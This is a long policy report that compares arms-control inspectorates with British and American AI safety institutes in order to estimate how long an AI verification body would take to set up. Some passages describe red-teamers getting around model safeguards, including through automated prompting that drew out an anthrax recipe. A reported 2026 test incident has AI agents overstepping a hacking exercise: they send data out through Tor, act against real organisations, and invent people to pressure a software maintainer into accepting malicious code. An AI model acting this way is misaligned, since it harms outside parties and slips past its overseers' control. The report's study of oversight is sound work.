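In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, brokered a deal under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors arrived on 1 October. The OPCW's executive council gave them more access than the convention does, including the right to visit almost any site that a member state linked to the weapons programme.

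Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It disabled its production equipment within a month, under OPCW supervision, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during the civil war. No inspectorate had done anything comparable so quickly. The OPCW could do so because Syria had said where the weapons were and feared air strikes if it didn't hand them over.

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. Its inspectors took samples and compared Syria's records with each other and with what officials said in interviews. Samples from a military research site contained traces of sarin and VX that the declaration did not explain. Syria amended its declaration more than fifteen times, often after the team confronted it with evidence. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19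 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden or never accounted for.

The team could therefore show that the declaration was false but not what was missing or where it was. It had the right to visit suspicious sites, but it needed somebody to tell it which ones. Meanwhile, routine work on declared sites continued, and in 2017 inspectors made five visits to Syrian production facilities that had already been destroyed (OPCW, 2018). In April of that year, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

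The OPCW was more successful at establishing who had used the weapons, but that also took years. A UN team working with the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed the team's renewal. In 2018 OPCW members voted to give the organization's own staff the job of identifying attackers. In April 2020 these investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). A year later members suspended Syria's right to vote, which had very little effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government.

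The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors back. By spring 2025 the OPCW had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the weapons programme. The old government had declared fewer than 30.

Libya's case was similar. The country joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, which inspectors checked. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government reported that he had kept back several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard gas.

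How long the OPCW took to find undeclared activity depended on where the activity was. Inspectors found undeclared equipment inside declared sites in 1997, within months of starting work. In Syria, they had evidence of undeclared nerve agents about 15 months after they arrived. But in Libya and Syria, inspectors learned about most of the hidden weapons or sites only after the governments that hid them had fallen.

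## National AI safety institutes since 2023

A government can set up a national AI safety institute with only a minister's decision and some money, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW needed treaties, so the first institutes started much sooner. The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, and Britain announced one the next day. Both employ specialists who test frontier models for their governments, and both had published results within 13 months. Neither has ever had the power to make a company hand over a model.

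### From announcement to first result

Britain started ahead of other countries. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. He reported that the department employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Lords committee remarked on its "continual name changes".

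The Commerce Department created the American institute at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that writes technical standards.

| Milestone | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 November 2023 (taskforce: 24 April 2023) | 1 November 2023 |
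| First director | Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, at the taskforce by September 2023 | Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, February 2024 |
| First staff | One researcher in June 2023; more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 | A chief technology officer in February 2024; five more senior staff in April |
| First budget | £100 million, April 2023 | Up to $10 million, March 2024 |
| First agreement with a company | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promise early or priority access, June 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements, August 2024 |
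| First published test of a frontier model | 20 May 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| From announcement to first published test | 200 days (13 months from the taskforce) | 384 days |

The first results from Britain's institute covered five unnamed models that were already public. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and simple tricks got around the safeguards on all five. The work was useful, but it didn't depend on any special access.

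The British and American institutes published their first pre-release test together on 19 November 2024, about 55 weeks after both were announced, although the British had spent six months preparing before that. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute found that publicly known techniques got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late to influence anyone deciding whether to use it on its first day.

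### What happens in a pre-release test

The company gives the testers a near-final version of the model, usually for a few days to a few weeks. The testers ask it questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon, give it long tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, and try to defeat its safeguards.

For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four of the British institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a full recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. After a test, the team tells the chatbot's developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and reports back.

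One of the institute's hardest tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This result proves that the model can complete the attack but gives only a rough estimate of how often, since a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have produced it. Narrowing the range takes more attempts, and testers with a short window may not have time for them.

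The testers have deeper access than customers in some ways. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that developers let the institute switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so that it can measure a model's underlying ability. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes OpenAI and Anthropic's work with the British and American bodies on safeguards in 2025. Anthropic said that year that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But the British institute's researchers get no information about how the companies trained their top models.

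The government decides what to publish, and some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It can also publish quickly, and its findings on Mythos Preview appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Two parts out of six

Measured against the six parts of a verification body, the two institutes looked like this in late 2026:

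| Part | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | None over companies; it is a research organisation inside a government department | None over companies; it is a unit of a standards agency |
| Declarations | Whatever companies choose to tell it | The same, since President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule in January 2025 |
| Instruments | Good tests for models; no means of learning what a data centre is running | Similar, on a smaller scale |
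| Trained people | More than 100 technical experts | A smaller team |
| Right of access | None; companies invite it in | None; companies invite it in |
| Consequences | None; it advises ministers and the company | None; it advises other agencies and the company |

Both have trained people and some of the instruments but lack the other four parts. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes the same point about Britain. It notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

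In October 2026 Britain's AI minister compared the present with the 1830s. Laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The AI institute has a hundred experts, but unlike the factory inspectors, they have no legal right to enter the sites they would need to inspect, the AI labs.

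### Slow access, small budgets and new names

The companies' promises were slow to produce results. In May 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that the British institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and give its reasons. It said a refusal would break the agreement made at Bletchley Park, but that agreement contained no penalties, so bad publicity was the only sanction anyone could propose.

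Access then improved. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), a review of the institute's first three years, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

Money has been a bigger problem in the United States. The American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, the same amount as in 2024. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The British government has committed £360 million to its institute over several years. Even so, only senior leaders there can earn more than £145,000, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty",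 which suggests they don't plan to stay.

The American institute's first director left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. NIST was also planning to dismiss probationary staff, which would have included many people at the institute because it was barely a year old.

The British and American institutes both changed their names and missions in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. This changed its work little, because it had always concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security. CAISI's new work included assessing foreign models, and in September it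 published an unfavourable evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

### Other institutes and the network

Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. By that autumn the institute had published guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024. Canada launched its institute that November with C$50 million over five years, and South Korea opened one the same month inside a state electronics laboratory.

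India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads its research across universities and other partners. South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis of the five because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it by name.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network. It first met in San Francisco that November, when Britain, the United States and Singapore presented a joint test of an open model from Meta. Later joint tests covered several languages and AI agents. The members wanted to learn whether laboratories in different countries would get the same result from the same test. The OPCW had a similar aim when it sent identical samples to national laboratories. At the end of 2025 the members replaced "safety institutes" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation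 and science".

Belfield's plan for an "IAEA for AI" starts with institutes like these, which would test frontier models together before growing into an agency that audits data centres. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so they can at least run each other's tests. But most of the models worth testing come from American companies, and institutes outside the US depend on those companies' goodwill. TNW describes an argument that the US government may see the network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

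### Washington takes testing in-house

In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Fall succeeded him the same month.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the leading role in testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". The government would then ask participating developers to provide those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research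 centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the standards.

Around the same time, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Budd raised reports of the order in a letter to two officials responsible for technology policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally and that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

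The administration finished the details of the new tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. It did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). By 10 September it still hadn't released the framework, which groups from both left and right had asked for (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

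Setup lag ends when a body produces findings that others can rely on. CAISI and its predecessor first met this standard in November 2024 and stopped meeting it 19 months later, because people outside the government can't rely on findings they never see. The US government may well be testing models more thoroughly than before, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking.

The toughest American action against a model that summer relied on export controls and had little to do with CAISI's role as a tester. According to Straight Arrow News, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to users abroad because of national security concerns. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

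### A British test goes wrong

On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

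In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider those choices as models improved. It has since tightened internet access, is adding live monitoring, and plans to have METR review the incident.

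Any organization that tests dangerous models at full strength will run this risk, and it needs containment as good as a lab's. To its credit, the institute published a fairly detailed account of its failure, which a testing body barred from publishing could not have done.

### Seventeen days without access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although it gave access to comparable American organisations. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the British government could still say that cooperation continued.

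Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute, the best-funded of its kind, until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The request interrupted the institute's work, but access returned after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest models again.

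Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

### The powers Britain wants

On 19 October the British government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. The law could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith thinks the clause is too broad and that Parliament had too little time to examine it.

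The powers are still some way off. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry have to follow the amendment, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November. A month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons business committee still listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and the lack of any power to stop a release.

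Ministers take the advice of Britain's AI Security Institute seriously. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also said that no reliable evidence showed today's safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter when he spoke to MPs and said he wanted an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

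The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that the institute will publish proposed international standards and that Britain will offer its expertise to other countries. The latest Budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, but the institute shares that sum with cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute doesn't always respond to Parliament with the same urgency. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in September that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

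### Fast because it was weak?

Britain's record is good evidence that a government can assemble a capable technical team in about a year. Its taskforce grew from one researcher to more than 30 technical staff in 11 months. In May 2024, when the team was already publishing results, MPs praised it as "impressive and growing", Research Professional News reported. By contrast, the IAEA's safeguards division had only five professional staff two years after the agency was founded.

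The British government recruited researchers to its AI Safety Institute on salaries far below the industry's by offering interesting work, early access to models and a sense of public duty. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the shares later rose enormously in value.

Sceptics can argue that Britain's institute started quickly because nobody had a reason to resist it. The labs could promise access in June 2023 because they could withdraw it at any time, and they may have preferred friendly testers to a regulator. Nobody had to negotiate definitions, appeals or penalties. The EU's AI Office does have powers to compel, but the law that grants them took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement. In Britain, almost three years passed between the institute's announcement and the first clause that might let the government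 demand a model.

The sceptics are right about access, but their argument applies much less well to staff. Engineers joined the institute for reasons other than its weakness, and a power to inspect would probably make the work more attractive to some of them. It might also make recruiting from the labs more awkward, since new inspectors would be judging former colleagues, with sanctions possible.

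Hiring before legislating also has a practical advantage, because the staff and tests will already be in place if Parliament gives the government a right to test models. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would create duties before anyone could check compliance. The risk is that ministers grow comfortable with voluntary access and put off the law until a company refuses to let the government test its models.

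A British law would still have limited reach, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked the terms could release its models in Britain later or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no general AI law when those delays occurred, so a right to demand models might cause more of them. The US government could compel the same companies far more easily, but so far it has relied on voluntary cooperation.

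## Inspectorates built in months, and treaties left without one

Britain's AI institute published its first test results 200 days after the government announced it, but it had no power to enter premises. Two arms inspectorates started faster and had strong legal powers from the first day. The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), which the United States created to check a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, began work within six months. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up to disarm Iraq after the 1991 war, took just over two months.

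| | OSIA | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Presidential directive, 15 January 1988 | Security Council resolution, 3 April 1991 |
| First inspection | 1 July 1988 | 9 June 1991 |
| Days between them | 168 | 67 |
| Where the staff came from | Mostly the US armed forces, with some civilian experts | Mostly experts lent by governments |
| Where inspectors could go | Sites listed in the treaty | Any site in Iraq, without notice |
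| What they looked for | Missiles, launchers and related equipment | Chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and the plants that made them |

### Counting missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspections could begin 30 days after the treaty took effect, and each side then had 60 days to check the other's declared sites. According to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, early estimates were that the job would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

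Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who spoke Russian and had served as an attaché in Moscow, took charge on 1 February 1988. About 40 military officers and sergeants joined him a week later. By mid-March he had 200 inspectors, and in April and May they practised on mock inspections. Lajoie chose the team leaders himself because he had no time to develop full training or guidance. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he recalled in the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. The staff worked 60 to 70 hours a week and still had too few logistics people.

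Some of the inspectors came from American missile units that the treaty was abolishing, so they already knew how a missile base worked and would soon need new jobs.

A team gave 16 hours' notice that it was flying to the Soviet Union, but named the site only after it landed. Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the inspectors there, whereas the IAEA's first rules required a week's notice. The inspectors searched every building, shed and vehicle large enough to hold a banned item, and counted and measured what they found. Lajoie stressed in *The INF Treaty* that he could send people only to the listed sites, so this was not an "anyplace, anytime" system. He said most of the work was not complicated, because the missiles were large and had "a very obvious physical signature".

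In 60 days, US teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites. Together, the two countries' inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to another part of the Federation of American Scientists' history.

The 168 days do not include the negotiations, which began in 1981, broke down in 1983 and resumed in 1985. By the time President Reagan ordered the agency's creation, the treaty already contained lists of sites, an agreed procedure for each type of inspection, and limits on team size. The OPCW's preparatory staff had to write much of the equivalent material themselves.

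*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts the INF system among several strong ones with no known major failures. That seems a little generous, because in 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Moscow had transferred them without telling Washington. Inspectors could not have found them by counting at the listed sites, so the INF system, like the IAEA's early inspections, was poor at finding what a declaration left out.

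### The gate at Votkinsk

The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the fence, but could not enter the plants.

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway cars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans planned to measure the stage through the canister with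 an X-ray scanner called CargoScan.

Until the scanner was ready, the American inspectors measured railway cars by hand and could choose eight missiles a year to inspect with the canister open. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year, they would have had a 10% chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, and about a 67% chance of finding at least one if ten of the 80 were disguised. That might have deterred a large violation, but the US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without the scanner.

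The scanner was ready in January 1990. In February Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store the scanner's magnetic tapes, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. On 9 March the Soviets began moving missiles out of the American compound without letting the inspectors scan them. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out a compromise. The Americans had the scanner working by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

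Inspectors reached Votkinsk in under six months, but their main instrument took another 21 months to start working, even though the treaty had authorised it and relations between the two governments were the best they had been in decades. An AI treaty that depended on network taps or secure processors could face similar arguments at every data centre.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah had an easier job and simpler tools. They watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They checked 400 to 500 vehicles a week, at first by eye, and measured the large ones with a tape and a fixed rod. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Soviets had four television cameras at Magna, compared with the Americans' 28 at Votkinsk. The American government built the inspectors an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the Soviets paid for it.

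Contractors did much of the routine work at Votkinsk. By September 1988 Hughes Technical Services had 23 people there, including engineers, linguists and cooks, while military officers led the site and dealt with Soviet officials. The resident inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

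### Iraq after the war

By 1 May 1991, four weeks after the Security Council's resolution, the UN had appointed UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, and 20 other commissioners. An exchange of letters with Iraq setting out the inspectors' rights took effect on 14 May, and the first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June.

The letters gave inspectors more power than any treaty described so far. According to the United Nations, they could inspect any number of sites at once, copy any record, interview officials, take samples out of the country and photograph from the air.

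UNSCOM relied on borrowed people and equipment. More than 1,000 inspectors from over 40 countries had served on its teams by the end of 1999. The British defence ministry estimated that about 220 of its staff had taken part (UK Parliament, 1999). UNSCOM spent $25 million to $30 million a year in cash, and governments lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that, bringing the full cost to about $75 million to $90 million a year.

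These powers produced results, but finding what Iraq had hidden took much longer than getting inspectors there. In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq listed 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. It admitted to another 89 missiles in March 1992. It conceded that it had an offensive biological programme only on 1 July 1995, almost four years after the first biological inspectors arrived. By then UNSCOM had what the United Nations calls "irrefutable evidence". Iraq still denied putting germs into weapons, and admitted it only the next month, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

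Iraq also obstructed the inspectors. In July 1992 it kept a team out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks, apparently long enough to remove records. Until November 1993 it refused to accept the long-term monitoring plan that the Security Council had approved in October 1991. UNSCOM had the right to unrestricted access, but often needed a threat from the Security Council to use it.

Borrowed staff also made it easier for Iraq to attack UNSCOM's independence. In 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The United Nations (2000) planned for most of UNMOVIC's staff to be UN employees who took no instructions from governments.

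UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's legal rights, but Iraq did not let it in until November 2002, nearly three years after its creation, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNSCOM therefore started in 67 days as much because of Iraq's weak position in 1991 as because of the UN's efficiency. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, so it could not spend years negotiating the rules as West Germany and Japan had done with the IAEA.

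### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. The Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

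Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an addition to the treaty in 1995. The draft would have created an organisation to collect declarations, visit declared laboratories and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, while America's European allies thought imperfect inspections were better than none.

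The American argument had some force. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and its owner can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors also cannot track bacteria by quantity as they do uranium, because a few cells can grow into a large stock. But Iraq suggests that determined inspectors can uncover a biological programme if they have several years and unusual powers.

Verification is back on the agenda for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group that must send recommendations on verification and six other subjects to a conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report.

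AI models, like bacteria, are easy to hide. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive. Unlike an inspector at Votkinsk, an inspector at a data centre's gate would have little chance of seeing a forbidden product leave.

### A network without a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite problem, because most of its monitoring system was built before the treaty took effect. Governments adopted it in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and by November 2023 only 35 had. A preparatory commission in Vienna built the monitoring system. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in the design, and by 2023 about 300 stations were monitoring for explosions and sampling the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six nuclear tests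 that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

The network works without the treaty in force because a nuclear explosion sends vibrations through the ground and sometimes releases gases that drift across borders. Governments can detect a test without entering the country that held it, as long as enough of them agree to host stations and share the data. But until the treaty takes effect, no one can demand an on-site inspection, and a country that tests a bomb doesn't violate a binding ban.

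Training an AI model produces no comparable signal that can be detected from abroad, and satellites can show little more than whether a data centre is busy. A monitoring network for AI would need sensors inside the buildings, installed with the owners' permission.

### What 99 verification mechanisms show

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database, built at Uppsala University in Sweden, of arms control agreements since 1817. Its second version, released in June 2025, covers 128 agreements. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analysing the database for lessons about AI.

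Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in agreements from 1959 to 2015, and sorted them by who did the inspecting:

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body the treaty created | } 5% for both kinds of body | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

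Chennery and colleagues trace the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace the same 99 to 33. In both analyses, separate organisations carry out 3 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of the 38 multilateral ones.

Two countries that inspect each other need two arrangements, one in each direction. Ten countries would need 90, and a hundred would need 9,900, so members of large treaties tend to share an inspectorate. Separate organisations carry out only 21% of all mechanisms, but they carry out 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violator. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters most when one side accuses another.

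The sample is small for such conclusions. Each agreement contributes about three mechanisms on average, and a few long US–Soviet treaties probably supply most of the bilateral ones. The data also cover what treaties permit, which may differ from what inspectors did. For example, the nine presumably include the OPCW's challenge inspection, which no member has ever used.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how intensive each treaty's verification was, on a scale from 0 to 100. START scored 58.69, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. More dangerous weapons had stronger verification on average, by about 14 points, but Wan and colleagues think politics better explains the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted strict checks on the other and could offer the same in return. The scores are useful only for large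 differences, because they depend on weights the team chose and put the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect each other's bases at any time.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, and called this a political choice. If that share applies to all 128 agreements in the database, about 50 treaties have no oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention is the best known treaty without inspectors.

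### Which advantages AI has

An AI inspectorate could borrow some of its staff, as OSIA and UNSCOM did. Soldiers could learn to count chips and check serial numbers in a few weeks. But governments cannot reassign AI companies' engineers to check training code the way the Pentagon reassigned missile officers. A treaty as strict as MIRI's would put thousands of these engineers out of their current jobs, as the INF Treaty did with the missile crews. Some of them might then become inspectors, but under a milder treaty they would keep their current jobs.

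Inspectors can count chips too, although one large data centre can hold more than ten times as many as the 7,681 items that the two superpowers' teams recorded. More importantly, an AI chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work, whereas an SS-20 at a listed base after the deadline was a violation in itself. The INF Treaty is therefore a good precedent for a rule such as "these chips stay off", but Votkinsk is a better one for a rule about what chips compute. Inspectors at Votkinsk only had to tell two missiles apart by a fixed 20 cm difference.

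An AI agreement could have the advantage of involving few parties if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues suggest that governments first oversee their own labs while they prepare for an international body. Domestic oversight involves even fewer parties, since most of the leading American models come from a handful of companies. But it would do little to reassure Beijing, which would have to trust Washington's inspectors.

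Political backing is the advantage AI verification most lacks. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, were both committed to the INF Treaty. UNSCOM had the Security Council's backing, and a recent war had shown Iraq what could happen if it refused to cooperate. No two governments have agreed to inspect each other's data centres. According to a separate essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), domestic politics is the binding constraint on agreements, because somebody at home has to be willing to pay for them. OSIA's planners expected to spend over $120 million a year in 1988 dollars to check one missile treaty, while the American centre that tests frontier AI was due to get about $10 million in 2026.

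## Estimating the setup time of an AI verification body

American inspectors reached the Soviet Union less than six months after President Reagan ordered an agency to send them. IAEA inspectors reached Norway more than five years after governments approved the agency's statute. Someone planning an AI inspectorate could cite either case and get whatever answer they liked. It is better to split the setup time into parts, look up how long each part has taken before, and add them together:

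setup time = L + max(R, S, I) + D

L is the time to a legal basis, meaning a treaty text, law or order that lets somebody start building the body. R is the time to write the detailed rules, S the time to hire and train staff, and I the time to get the instruments working. "Max" means that only the longest of these three times counts, because different people can do the jobs at once. D is the time the inspected parties need to declare what they have and inspectors need to make their first visits.

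### How long it has taken before

| Body | Proposal to legal basis | Legal basis to first inspection or published result | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | About 1 month | 2 months | Borrowing experts |
| OSIA | About 6 years | 6 months | Training staff; the treaty already contained the rules |
| British AI institute | Almost none | 13 months | Hiring |
| American AI institute | Almost none | 13 months | Hiring and agreements with companies |
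| US audit oversight board | 8 months | 25 months | Staff, standards and a first round of inspections |
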